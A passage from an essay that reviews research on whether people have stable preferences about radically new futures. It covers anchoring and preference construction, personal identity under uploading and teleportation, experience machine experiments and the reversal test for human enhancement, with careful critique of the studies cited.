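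Only 81 students took part in that experiment. On average, those who had first considered paying to attend wanted to be paid $1.13, and the rest wanted $4.46. So the question affected whether many students would pay or wanted to be paid, but it didn't make the event generally popular. Ariely and colleagues also deliberately chose an ambiguous experience, and they accept that some experiences are plainly good or bad. They add that many of life's largest decisions, such as marrying or emigrating, involve a mixture of experiences that is harder to judge than a poetry reading. Moving to an uploaded society would presumably be another such decision.

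### How strong is the anchoring effect?

The pull of a starting figure, which psychologists call anchoring, probably affects prices less than these experiments suggest. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), found very weak anchoring for common goods and none for lotteries. The economist Fabio Tufano and his co-authors repeated one of the noise experiments and found a more modest effect than the original, according to a summary from the Nottingham School of Economics.

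That replication was less decisive than it may sound. The research-methods blog Data Colada compares the two experiments by dividing the difference between the groups' average prices by the spread of the prices. This gives 0.94 for the original and 0.26 for the replication, but the second figure's margin of error extends to 0.64, which would still be a sizeable effect. Nearly half of the prices in the replication were ten cents or less, which made differences hard to detect. A 2021 meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found that anchoring had a moderate effect on prices on average.

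A moderate effect is enough to show that people often lack an exact price for things, but not that their valuations are mostly arbitrary. Someone whose price for a bottle of wine moves from $12 to $15 already had a fairly good idea of its value. The evidence for reversals between choosing and pricing is stronger, since economists who tried to eliminate them kept finding them.

### Practice, markets and discovery

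Economists eventually made preference reversals disappear in experiments that combined a market with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Letting people trade bets wasn't enough on its own. Grether and Cox (1996) reported one of these experiments in *The preference reversal phenomenon*.

Plott generalized from such findings to the discovered preference hypothesis, according to which people have stable preferences but don't automatically know how to act on them. On this view, their first attempts in an unfamiliar setting can be impulsive or confused, but with practice, feedback and a reason to care about the outcome, they find out what they want and choose accordingly. Plott could therefore regard the casino reversals as mistakes due to inexperience.

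But people can become consistent without discovering anything. Ariely and colleagues had small groups bid against each other in auctions for the chance to earn money by listening to the noise. Within each group the bids converged, as they would if people were learning how unpleasant they found it. But groups that had started with a $1 figure didn't converge with groups that had started with 10 cents. The $1 groups were paid an average of 59 cents per noise, and the 10-cent groups 8 cents. The bidders had apparently learned from one another's arbitrary prices. Ariely and colleagues note that bidders in Cox and Grether's auctions also adjusted to the market price, so agreement there may have arisen in a similar way.

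Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take a position between Plott's and the view that people construct their preferences afresh each time. A first-time parent may not know whether they want a heavy or a light pushchair, but is sure after a year of pushing a heavy one. To test which kinds of experience settle preferences in this way, they had 84 students evaluate noises that varied in loudness, length and reward. Some only read descriptions, some also heard the noises, and others chose between pairs. Preferences settled fastest among those who faced hard choices, such as a louder noise with a larger reward against a quieter one with a smaller reward. This supports the idea that people develop stable preferences by making trade-offs, but it can't show whether the students discovered preferences they already had or formed new ones.

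The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson has argued that people can have inherent preferences even about things they haven't encountered. These are dispositions to like or dislike something, and they may stay dormant until the person experiences it. Someone who has never eaten a mango may already be disposed to love mangoes, however inconsistently they answer questions about them. This seems right about food, and it could also be true of some aspects of life as an upload. But a person disposed to enjoy living in an uploaded society doesn't necessarily rank that society above the present one, because they may also care about what happens to everyone else and whether the upload who enjoys it is really them.

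### Asking again later

If people construct a preference to make a decision, it may not outlast the decision. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007) asked 28 students to rate features of jobs and then choose between two offers. One offer had a better office and a shorter commute, and the other had a higher salary and more holiday. By the time the students had chosen, they rated the attractions of their chosen job more highly, and those of the other job less highly, than they had at the start. A week later the ratings had returned to roughly their original level. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the ratings did so within 15 minutes.

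The students' evaluations changed and then returned to where they started, which suggests that their underlying evaluations were fairly stable. This supports the view that people have defined preferences, at least about commutes and offices. It is less clear that the weight the students gave each feature was stable. After choosing a job, they gave less weight to its drawbacks, and that weight had not clearly recovered a week later.

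Some people's answers to moral questions stay unstable for longer. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including their number of dependent children, past violent crimes and years on the waiting list. Six of the cases came up twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the case, and most often when the trade-offs were difficult.

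Those figures should be compared with a little over a third, which is how often someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their most common answer. That rate is below half because whichever answer came up more often counts as the usual one. On the hardest cases, people were much more consistent than a coin toss but far from fully consistent. Keswani and colleagues also found that the changes had different causes. Some people came to rely on fewer features of the patients, which might reflect a considered change of mind or just tiredness, and others seemed to vary at random. We can't tell from choices alone which of a person's answers, if any, they would stand by.

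### Worlds that nobody can rehearse

Even if Plott's hypothesis is true, it offers little reassurance about people's preferences over radically new states. People discover their preferences about bets by playing dozens of them, losing money and trying again. Nobody could try out a whole uploaded society repeatedly before deciding whether to create it, and the decision might be irreversible. People who answer questions about such a society are therefore like beginners, whose answers Plott doesn't trust.

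Hoeffler and Ariely had students make hard choices between noises, and the students heard the noises they chose. An interviewer could have people make similar choices between imaginary societies, or ask them the same question repeatedly. But if people only imagine the outcomes, their answers may become steadier because they remember what they said before. The noise auctions show that people can easily settle on an arbitrary figure, even with real feedback.

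It helps to ask people for rankings instead of amounts. The question "How many years of ordinary life would you give up to live in an uploaded society?" invites an arbitrary number, as the question about the noise and the vinegar drink did. People will probably answer more reliably if asked to compare two uploaded societies that differ only in whether the residents own the computers they run on. That is like comparing a keyboard with a trackball. Comparing an uploaded society with the present world is more like comparing clean air with a computer, because the two differ in kind. People's answers about clean air and computers depended heavily on how they were asked, even though they had experience of both.

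An experimenter could also adapt the poetry test by asking half the respondents whether they would pay to move to the uploaded society, and the other half whether they would move if paid. Everyone would then say whether they would move for free. If the two groups answered that last question very differently, many respondents probably had no settled view of whether moving would be good or bad for them. If the groups agreed, that would count against one kind of preference construction, but both groups could still be responding to something else in the description, such as the word "uploaded".

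## Being uploaded, copied or teleported

Someone invited to move to an uploaded society might first want to know whether the uploaded person would be them. People who want to stay alive rarely have to ask this, because a person's body, brain, memories and character normally continue together.

Teleportation, copying and uploading are imaginary procedures that each produce somebody with a person's memories and character but not their original body. A teleporter scans the person's body, destroys it and builds an exact copy elsewhere out of new matter. A copier builds the same copy but leaves the original alive. Uploading could either destroy the brain or leave it intact. Philosophers call the link between the original person and the resulting one psychological continuity, as long as the later memories and character derive from the earlier ones in the right way.

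### One machine, two descriptions

In *The Self and the Future*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1970) imagined a machine that swaps the information in the brains of two people, A and B. Before the swap, an experimenter announces that he will afterwards give one of the two resulting people $100,000 and torture the other. He asks A and B to choose, on purely selfish grounds, which body should get which treatment.

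Suppose A wants the money to go to B's body and the torture to A's body. B wants the reverse, and the experimenter does what B wants. The person in B's body, who has A's memories, will complain that he chose the opposite. The person in A's body will remember being B and be delighted with his choice. It looks as though A and B have swapped bodies and both chose wisely. Williams gets the same result if A enters the machine hoping to escape his anxiety and B hoping to escape terrible memories. Afterwards the person in B's body still has the anxiety, and the person in A's body still has the memories. Identifying with one's memories and character seems to be the only rational course.

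Williams then gives a different story. A captor tells a prisoner that he will torture him tomorrow, and the prisoner is terrified. The captor adds that by then the prisoner will have forgotten this conversation and the rest of his life. He will instead have false memories that a machine has copied from another living person's brain. None of this seems comforting, because the prisoner can imagine going mad and then being hurt, and he would dread both.

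But the captor has described what the machine does to A and left out only what happens to B. The prisoner fears for whoever will have his present body, although in the body-swap story A had good reason to choose that person for the torture.

Williams thinks the prisoner's fear rests on a sound principle, that no psychological change short of something like unconsciousness stops a person from feeling pain, whatever they then believe or remember. He accepts that other fears can depend on the person's psychology. Someone terrified of heights has less reason to dread a mountain top if they will lose the phobia before they get there.

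A defender of the body-swap story could say that the captor has left out the most important fact, namely that someone with the prisoner's memories will wake up in another body. Williams answers with a series of cases, each ending with the torture of the person in A's body:

1. A loses all his memories.
2. A loses his memories and his character changes.
3. A acquires a new character and fictitious memories.
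4. The new character and memories happen to fit a real person, B.
5. A machine copies them from B's brain and leaves B as he was.
6. The machine also puts A's memories and character into B's brain.

A clearly has reason to fear the torture in case 1, and Williams can't find a later case where the fear should stop. Case 6 differs from case 5 only in what happens to B. If we say that A has moved to B's body in case 6, then the person in A's body isn't A. That person is exactly the same in case 5, so he isn't A there either. Since nobody else in case 5 has a better claim to be A, we would have to say that A no longer exists. But it is hard to say when he stopped existing, because he surely survives amnesia, and it seems irrelevant whether his false memories match a stranger's.

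This looks like the puzzle of the heap, and the natural response is that there is no sharp line. Williams thinks this may satisfy an observer but is useless to A. If a gunman is going to shoot one of five hostages, each can be partly afraid and partly hopeful, because one of them will turn out to be the victim. But if there is no answer to whether A will be the one in pain, it will never turn out that he is or that he isn't. He can't expect half-pain either. If he imagines the torture from the inside, he assumes that it will happen to him, and if he decides that he can't, he assumes that it won't. Williams thinks settling the matter by convention seems even worse. A court could reasonably decide who owns A's house after the operation, but it would make no sense for A to stop fearing the torture because of what a court would call him.

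Williams says he isn't at all clear which choice would be wise. He tentatively suggests that A should direct the pain to B's body, though he calls this choice risky. His reason is that the experimenter arranged things to look like a neat swap, when the same methods could have produced two people with A's memories, or none.

The conflict differs from the framing effects found with surgery. A patient who notices that "90% alive" and "10% dead" describe the same outcome can correct for the wording, but Williams still found both of his stories persuasive even though he knew they described the same procedure.

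### Whose pain the story describes

One difference between the stories is that the captor says "you" throughout. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the self and the future*, tests whether this matters with another version. The captor now tells the prisoner that he will wake up with all his own memories but in a strange body, and be tortured in it. Somebody else will wake up in the prisoner's old body and receive a reward. This version is just as frightening and as easy to follow. The prisoner can imagine ending up in either body, so imagining the procedure from the inside doesn't favour the body over the mind, as Williams thought it did.

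Ninan argues that these first-person judgments support what Parfit called the simple view, which holds that who a person is does not depend on the continuity of their body, brain or mind. The machine does the same thing in both stories, so if both are possible, those continuities don't determine where the prisoner ends up. Ninan does not conclude that the simple view is true, since being able to imagine something is only some evidence that it could happen.

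Another, less ambitious explanation is that the captor in each story stipulates who will suffer, and the listener takes his word for it. If so, the listener's fear doesn't reveal which outcome they rank as worse for themselves, because the storyteller has already told them which person they will be. The same problem arises when an interviewer asks, "Would you like to live for a thousand years as an upload?" The wording assumes that the upload would be "you", and a respondent who says yes may never have considered whether it would be.

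### Parfit's teleporter

In *The unimportance of identity*, Derek Parfit (1995) imagines pressing a button on Earth. A machine destroys his body while recording the exact state of every cell, and sends the information by radio to Mars, where another machine builds a perfect copy. The person who wakes up on Mars seems to remember pressing the button. Some people think this is just the fastest way to travel. Others think the traveller dies and a mere "Replica" takes his place.

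Everyone in the dispute agrees that the replica is exactly similar to the traveller, but they disagree about whether he is numerically the same person. Parfit illustrates the distinction with two white billiard balls, which can be exactly similar, or qualitatively identical, and still be two balls.

In what Parfit calls the Branch-Line Case, the scanner leaves the original alive. The traveller remains on Earth, can talk to his replica on Mars, and will die of a heart attack a few days later. Parfit accepts that the replica is someone else, since the replica feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself. But Parfit (1987) still calls the traveller's prospect "about as good as ordinary survival", because the replica will look after the traveller's children and write the book he had planned. Most of us would conclude that the prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death.

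Parfit's reasoning is easier to follow if a person divides in two. Suppose the teleporter destroys the traveller and builds one replica on Mars and another on Venus. The replicas are two different people, so the traveller can't be identical to both, and neither has a better claim to be him. Yet the replica on Mars has the same memories, from the same source, as he would have had if the machine on Venus had broken down. If having a single replica would have been as good as surviving, it is hard to see how a second replica could make the traveller's fate as bad as death. As Tierney, Howard and colleagues explain in *How Many of Us are There?*, Parfit concluded that division destroys identity without destroying what matters in survival. He thought that what matters is chiefly psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees and consists of direct links such as remembering an experience or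 carrying out an earlier intention.

Parfit and Williams both rely on the idea that what happens to someone else shouldn't change a person's own prospects. Williams uses it to argue that A should keep fearing for his old body even when B's brain receives A's memories. Parfit uses it to argue that the traveller shouldn't care whether he is the same person as the replica.

The argument can also be reversed. Someone sure that the traveller on the branch line is facing death may conclude that a replica was never as good as survival, even when the original was gone and there was only one replica. Parfit's examples don't seem decisive against this view. A dying parent has good reason to be glad that a replica will bring up the children and finish the book, but would have much the same reason if a devoted friend were going to do it. Being glad about this is a preference about how the world goes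 after one's death, and it needn't mean that the parent regards the replica's future as their own.

### How philosophers answer

Even professional philosophers disagree about these cases. The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked philosophers whether a teleporter that uses new matter means survival or death. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show that 40% of the 1,575 who answered accepted or leaned towards death, 35% towards survival, and about a quarter gave some other answer. A smaller share thought a person would survive having their brain replaced with a digital emulation. Of the 1,016 philosophers who answered that question, 27% accepted or leaned towards survival and 54% towards death.

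The psychological view of personal identity was the most popular, with 44% support, against 19% for the biological view and 15% for the view that identity is a further fact. Only 27% thought that people survive uploading, so many of those who favour the psychological view presumably don't, even though that view might seem to imply that both procedures preserve the person. They may doubt that a computer could be conscious, in which case nobody would survive. Or they may think that psychological continuity has to depend on a brain.

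The philosophers judged only whether a person would survive teleportation or uploading, so their answers don't show whether they would choose either one. In the same survey, they did say whether they would enter an experience machine, which supplies pleasant but unreal experiences.

### Testing Williams's prediction

In *Intuitions about personal identity*, Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno (2010) asked non-philosophers about cases like Williams's. They found that the description affected whether people thought someone must keep their psychological characteristics to survive. Tierney and colleagues, who include Nichols, report that over 70% of participants mentioned psychological factors such as memory or personality when simply asked what makes a future person the same person as you. More than 80% denied that someone with none of their memories could be them. But when people imagined an operation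 that would permanently erase their thoughts, memories and personality, followed by a series of painful injections, they overwhelmingly agreed that they would feel the pain.

Nichols and Bruno nevertheless thought their results gave some support to the psychological view, because people mostly kept to it even after considering a case that suggested the opposite view. They found the same pattern whether the stories were about "you" or somebody else, so the choice of pronoun alone doesn't explain the conflict.

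A later study, *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, disputes that people's judgments conflict. In its first experiment, each participant read one of eight stories about having an operation. In half of the stories, doctors transplanted the participant's brain, with its memories and character, into a new body exactly like the old one. In the other half, they wiped the brain to prevent an infection. The operation either succeeded or failed, and painful injections either did or didn't follow. The researchers designed the failures to remove psychological continuity from the transplant stories and bodily continuity from the wiping stories.

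If Williams was right, people should say that they survive a transplant only if their memories do, but that they survive a brain wipe if their body does. Instead, in all eight stories, a majority judged that they survived. In the stories without injections, fewer people thought they had survived a failed operation than a successful one, but failure made no detectable difference in the stories with injections.

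A second experiment tried three ways of making survival seem less likely:

- Some stories stated that no stream of consciousness would connect the patient's mental states before and after a brain wipe or a failed transplant.
- Some gave the person who woke up a new name, to help readers imagine that a new person had come into existence.
- Some replaced the doctors with scientists who had no interest in whether the patient survived.

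Majorities still judged that they survived. Only the new name had a detectable effect, and only when the brain wipe went wrong. When the researchers asked readers of those stories directly whether they were the person with the new name, 62.5% said yes.

The researchers excluded more than half of their participants. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and offered 85 cents for about seven minutes' work. In the first experiment they excluded 784 of 1,517 people, mostly for failing comprehension questions about the story, leaving 733. In the second they excluded 1,202 of 2,311, leaving 1,109. They note that in Nichols and Bruno's research, 33% and 44% of introductory philosophy students failed to understand similar stories. That makes the exclusions less suspicious, but it also suggests that many people who answer an ordinary survey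 about uploading don't understand what they are evaluating.

### What the disagreement leaves standing

The two sets of results are closer than their conclusions suggest. When Nichols and Bruno used a scale from 0 to 9 for the transplant story, the average answer was 5.95 if the patient's memories survived and 4.09 if they didn't. As *On Scepticism* notes, 4.09 is only just below the midpoint of 4.5, so people did not firmly reject survival without memories. Both studies found that people are less inclined to think they survive a transplant that destroys their memories, and that most people expect to feel pain after a brain wipe. The studies differ on whether most people think that a patient who loses all their memories in a transplant has died.

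*On Scepticism* suggests that people have a very undemanding idea of survival, perhaps one in which a featureless soul can persist without any particular body or memories. People might also have a second idea of survival tied to responsibility and planning, and a third for keeping track of bodies. This would explain why most people say they would survive in every case, while some change their answer when their memories are lost.

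A more mundane explanation is that "Do you survive the procedure?" sounds like a question about whether the patient is alive when the operation ends. The stories with injections replaced that question with one about feeling pain, and a yes counted as survival. *Folk concepts of person and identity*, a reply to Nichols and Bruno, questions whether experiments of this kind adequately distinguish judgments of numerical identity from judgments of similarity. The readers who identified themselves with the newly named patient are some evidence that people meant more than that a patient was alive, though over a third of readers did not make that identification.

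Since each participant in the first experiment read only one story, the results can't show whether individuals contradict themselves. Despite the majority in every group, many people might change their minds if they read a second story. Testing this would require giving the same people both of Williams's stories, ideally weeks apart, and then telling them that both describe the same procedure. None of the eight stories involved a computer. The closest case to uploading may be one that the psychologist Lance Rips and his colleagues used, in which surgeons put a man's brain into a robot, though an upload would not keep his brain. Participants tended to judge that he was still the same man only if the brain kept his memories.

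### Caring about the future in more than one way

People may have several ideas of survival, and Tierney and colleagues present evidence that their concern for themselves depends on more than one of them. In experiments by Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky, some students read that a person's core identity changes radically around graduation, and others read that it stays much the same. Those who read about radical change were less willing to wait for a larger reward, as if the money would go to someone they cared about less.

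Tierney and colleagues used the same texts with 132 people who imagined having to get a root canal in a week or a year. People were more anxious when the root canal was a week away, but whether they had read that identity changes or stays the same had no detectable effect on their anxiety. The researchers suggest that people imagine future pain from a first-person perspective, without considering whether the person in the dentist's chair will share their character.

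The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a small effect, and its findings about a root canal may not apply to uploading, which replaces the brain. If the pattern does hold for uploading, a person could dread an upload's pain as their own but see little point in saving money for the upload. People asked "Would it be you?" would then have to give one answer for two different attitudes.

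### Approving of a scientist who uploads himself

The largest studies of attitudes to uploading barely address the question of identity. Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues in Finland had people read about a scientist whose brain cells are replaced one by one by tiny machines, which copy the workings of each cell to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated statements such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct fashion".

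*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) describes four studies with 952 people in total. People more interested in science fiction approved more of mind uploading, and those who cared more about moral purity approved less. In one study of 221 people, those more afraid of death also approved more, but the link faded once the analysis included how easily people felt sexual disgust. It made no detectable difference whether the scientist in the story moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, or whether his old heart kept beating.

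In a sample of 1,007 English-speaking adults, *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) found that people who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for personal gain, approved more of mind uploading. Psychopathy did not predict approval. An exploratory analysis of the same sample, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), found that approval averaged 4.58 out of 7 among people who believed there was no afterlife, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in one. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things approved slightly less.

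Laakasuo and his colleagues suggest that antisocial people might be more likely than others to upload themselves. This goes beyond their evidence, because participants judged someone else's conduct and didn't say whether they would do the same. A person can think a scientist has a right to upload himself but be horrified at the thought of doing it, or can want to upload despite thinking it wrong.

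The story also describes the scientist waking up in the computer, which implies to readers that the scientist survived, including any who would have called the procedure suicide. The researchers chose a procedure that destroys the body, partly to avoid having two copies of the same mind, so their results don't show how people would react to the Branch-Line Case.

### From survival to preference

Whether someone wants to be uploaded doesn't depend only on whether they think they would survive. A person with a terminal illness might believe that uploading is death and still prefer it to an ordinary death, because the upload could comfort their family. A healthy person might be certain they would survive and still refuse because they would miss having a body.

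Many people, though, care enormously whether they would survive, and if they have no answer to that question, they may have no preference about the procedure either. Philosophers disagree about how to understand this lack of an answer.

On the simple view, a hesitant traveller may just not know whether they would survive. They want to use the teleporter if they will be the one who wakes up on Mars, and otherwise they don't. They could treat the decision as a gamble and estimate their probability of surviving, as a utility model of uploading might. This fits Williams's remark that his own choice would be risky. But it's hard to see what could count as evidence for the estimate. The person on Mars would report a successful journey whether or not the traveller had died, so even a million such reports wouldn't show whether travellers survive. Finding out whether an upload would be conscious seems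 easier, but it wouldn't establish whose consciousness it was.

Theodore Sider thinks there may be no fact to be ignorant of. On his view, as Tierney and colleagues report it, ordinary thought contains two concepts of a persisting person, and neither is the standard one. The word "me" would then be indeterminate in Williams's case, and so would any preference that depended on it. Chang's test of stipulating a boundary is useful here. If a law declared that teleported people were the same people as before, some travellers might happily teleport. Others would still be afraid, which suggests that they cared about more than how to apply a word. Williams's objection to indeterminacy has similar force, but it shows only that we don't know how to feel about a future that is indeterminately ours, not that we could never face one.

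Parfit thought that the traveller already knows everything important. The replica will have the traveller's memories and character but not the traveller's body, and in his view there is no deeper fact about whether they are the same person. The traveller still has to work out which of these relations is worth caring about. Parfit believed there are good reasons to care about the psychological one, so he didn't regard the choice as arbitrary. But if the reasons don't settle the question, or people weigh them differently, a traveller may have to decide, and would then be constructing a preference instead of discovering one.

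Deciding may not change how the traveller feels. A person could accept every step of Parfit's argument, book a ticket to Mars, and still be too afraid to press the button. We couldn't tell from that alone whether the fear revealed a preference they had always held or was a habit from a world where losing one's body had always meant death.

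## Simulated lives and altered human abilities

Someone can be certain of surviving a procedure and still not want the life that follows. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about life inside a machine that supplies any experience its user wants. They have also argued about drugs, implants and gene editing that would change people's abilities. Critics suspect that many people who reject these options are only resisting change. They test this by asking what people would choose if they already lived in the machine or already had the changed abilities.

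### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined scientists who could stimulate a person's brain so that they seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while they actually floated in a tank. Users would pick their experiences from a large library every two years, and wouldn't know they were in the tank while they were in it. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay outside to look after others. Nozick asked whether we would plug in for life, and thought we would realize that we wouldn't.

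Nozick wanted to show that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. That would count against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a person's life go better or worse for them. He thought people want to do things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, the machine limits its users to a reality made by people, with nothing deeper behind it.

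Nozick then imagined other machines that would supply what the experience machine lacked. Before plugging in, people could use a transformation machine to become whatever sort of person they wanted to be. A result machine would bring about in the world whatever they would have achieved themselves. Nozick still found something missing, and suggested that people want to live their own lives, in contact with reality.

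Most people turn the machine down. Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's original question to 79 students, and 66 of them preferred reality. PhilPeople reports that 77% of 1,642 philosophers would not enter and 13% would. But a majority's preference doesn't prove that contact with reality is good for people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Nozick's argument works best as a claim that people refuse because reality really is valuable. The argument is weaker if something else explains the refusals. About a third of the students who refused gave reasons that seemed to ignore what the story said, such as doubting that the machine would work.

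### Waking up in the machine

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, turned the question around. In an experiment that The Chronicle of Higher Education described, undergraduates imagined a stranger at the door who tells them that their whole life so far has been a computer program, because someone plugged them into an experience machine by mistake. He offers to unplug them. The share who wanted to leave depended on what they learned about their real life:

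- 54% wanted to leave when they learned nothing about it.
- 13% wanted to leave when they were really a prisoner in a maximum-security prison.
- 50% wanted to leave when they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

In a fourth version, the stranger added that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, and about 41% wanted to leave.

De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have, whether or not it is real, which would be a case of status quo bias. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates this bias with a study of two groups of electricity customers. One group had a reliable but expensive supply, and the other had a cheaper, less reliable one. When they chose among six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of each group preferred the one labelled as their own, and only 6% wanted what the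 other group had.

The experiment supports De Brigard's conclusion less firmly than it may appear. Each version had only 24 students (Weijers 2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*), so the difference between 54% and 50% is one person. The Internet Encyclopedia gives 13% as the result of reversing the question, but that figure comes from the version in which real life is a prison. Staying in the machine to avoid prison shows that people care about comfort, which is not in dispute.

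The version without details is a better test. In it, 46% of De Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine and 54% chose to leave, while 84% of Weijers's students refused to enter one. About 84% should have stayed if people cared only about keeping the life they had, or left if they cared only about reality. Both therefore seem to matter, though the comparison is rough. De Brigard never asked his own students Nozick's question, and Nozick's machine offers bliss, whereas De Brigard's had apparently supplied the ordinary lives the students already knew.

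### What people would be leaving behind

Basil Smith argued in 2011 that De Brigard's students would have had to give up particular people and places, and that it is rational to want to keep them. Weijers's own reversed story, the Trip to Reality, has the same complication. Someone visits reality and finds that most of their friends and family are in machines or don't exist, and that their real father is not the man they know as Dad. Even people who value reality highly might go back to the machine after that.

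Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, tested how much relationships matter. He asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that would give them a more enjoyable life with simulated versions of the people they loved, and 42% said yes. Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would have no further contact with them anywhere. In this group, 68% said yes. Both groups started out in reality and the machine offered them the same thing, but the second group could no longer be with their family and friends by staying in reality.

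This suggests that much of what looks like love of reality, or fear of change, is attachment to particular people. It doesn't show that people would be happy with copies of their loved ones, since someone in the second group might have wanted their real family and accepted the simulation as a poor substitute.

### Choosing for someone with no starting point

Another way to deal with status quo bias is to use a scenario that has no status quo. Weijers told students about a stranger named Boris who has unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, where he had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences. Boris must now pick one for good, and will forget having chosen. When asked what would be best for Boris, 54.5% recommended the machine, whereas 16% had chosen Nozick's machine for themselves.

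Boris's divided past seems to have contributed little to the difference in the published experiment. In an earlier run, 60% of 124 students recommended the machine when Boris had a divided past, and 48% of 93 did so when he didn't, a gap that could just about be due to chance. The rest of the change from 16% must have other causes. Weijers had rewritten the story to remove distractions, and people may also be more willing to recommend a strange life to Boris than to live it themselves.

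Richard Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that Boris would enjoy life far more in the machine, so someone can value reality and still think that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 recommended reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

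The Internet Encyclopedia objects that Rowland gave participants no way to answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist should. That is a fair criticism, but people who thought the lives equal would presumably have split about evenly between the boxes. Rowland also asked for reasons, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A more serious limitation is that the result shows which life most people prefer when nothing else is at stake, but not how strongly they prefer it. Someone who cared about reality only as a tie-breaker would have given the same answer as someone who would sacrifice years of happiness for it.

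It also casts doubt on the idea that people have no views about simulated lives. People agreed overwhelmingly about Boris, even though he has no single status quo to protect. They divide when they have to weigh reality against pleasure. Chad Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, likewise treats answers about the machine as calculations about trade-offs. He objects that the earlier experiments made people choose between reality and the machine, without letting them say they didn't know or how certain they were. Someone with no ranking of the two lives would still have had to pick one.

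Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found another large change in 2018, when they replaced the machine with a pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, 29% of people accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. The options differ in more than framing. The pill changes how a person feels but leaves them among real people and events, so someone who values contact with reality has a reason to take the pill and refuse the machine. People may also be more comfortable with pills than with electrodes, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

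### Raising and lowering intelligence

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a general test for status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006), an article about human enhancement. The test applies to anything that can increase or decrease, such as average intelligence. Suppose someone believes that a treatment to make everyone slightly cleverer would have bad consequences overall. If they also think it would be bad to make everyone slightly less clever, they must believe the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. It would be surprising if people happened to have exactly the right amount of intelligence, so Bostrom and Ord think the objector should justify this belief. If the objector can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

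People sometimes have good reasons to oppose changing a human trait. Evolution may have balanced the trait against others that people need, or the change may be risky or expensive. For example, a person who has just learned to drive on the left can reasonably oppose switching to the right without thinking that the left is better.

Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test. In it, a chemical has got into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Most people would presumably want the therapy. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. The damage will heal, the therapy will go on working, and everyone will become cleverer than people are today. Bostrom and Ord ask whether we should put more poison in the water to prevent this.

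Almost nobody would say yes. Someone who accepts the therapy but refuses the poison lets intelligence rise, so they aren't trying to keep it where it is. They also aren't simply in favour of doing nothing, since they accepted the therapy. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case that the therapy would have been good even without the chemical.

The story doesn't answer every worry about enhancement. By the time the chemical disappears, people have lived with the therapy for years and know that it is safe. Someone who opposes enhancement today because it might go wrong can accept the therapy to avoid inevitable brain damage, and later refuse the poison, without contradicting themselves. People may also reject the poison because poisoning people is wrong, not because they want higher intelligence.

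Other philosophers deny that favouring what already exists is a bias. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), G. A. Cohen argues that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even if we could replace it with something slightly better. Parents don't wish to exchange their child for a more talented one, for example. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Jacob Nebel argues that such a view could make some status quo bias fully rational. This defence seems stronger for people, friendships and places than for an average level of intelligence, which is not a particular thing that anyone could cherish. It might apply to someone's own character, though.

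### Objections to mastery and design

Two well-known critics of enhancement make objections that the reversal test barely touches, because the test concerns consequences.

Michael Sandel (2007), in *The Case against Perfection*, objects to the wish to master human nature. He thinks people should regard their talents, and especially their children, as gifts that are not wholly their own doing. He argues that parenthood teaches an "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he takes from the theologian William May, and that parents who design their children lose this openness. Sandel accepts medicine that heals, which he thinks respects natural human capacities. He also fears that selecting talents would weaken solidarity. Successful people have reason to share with others partly because they know their talents were a matter of luck, and they might stop believing this if they or their parents had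 chosen those talents.

Jürgen Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, is concerned with who decides to alter a person's genes. Teenagers can argue with the way their parents raised them, and can come to reject it, but they can't argue with a genetic programme their parents chose before they were born. Habermas thinks this could stop a person from seeing themselves as the sole author of their own life, and would make parent and child unequal in a way the child could never undo. He allows genetic treatment for serious disease, since we can assume the future person would agree to it.

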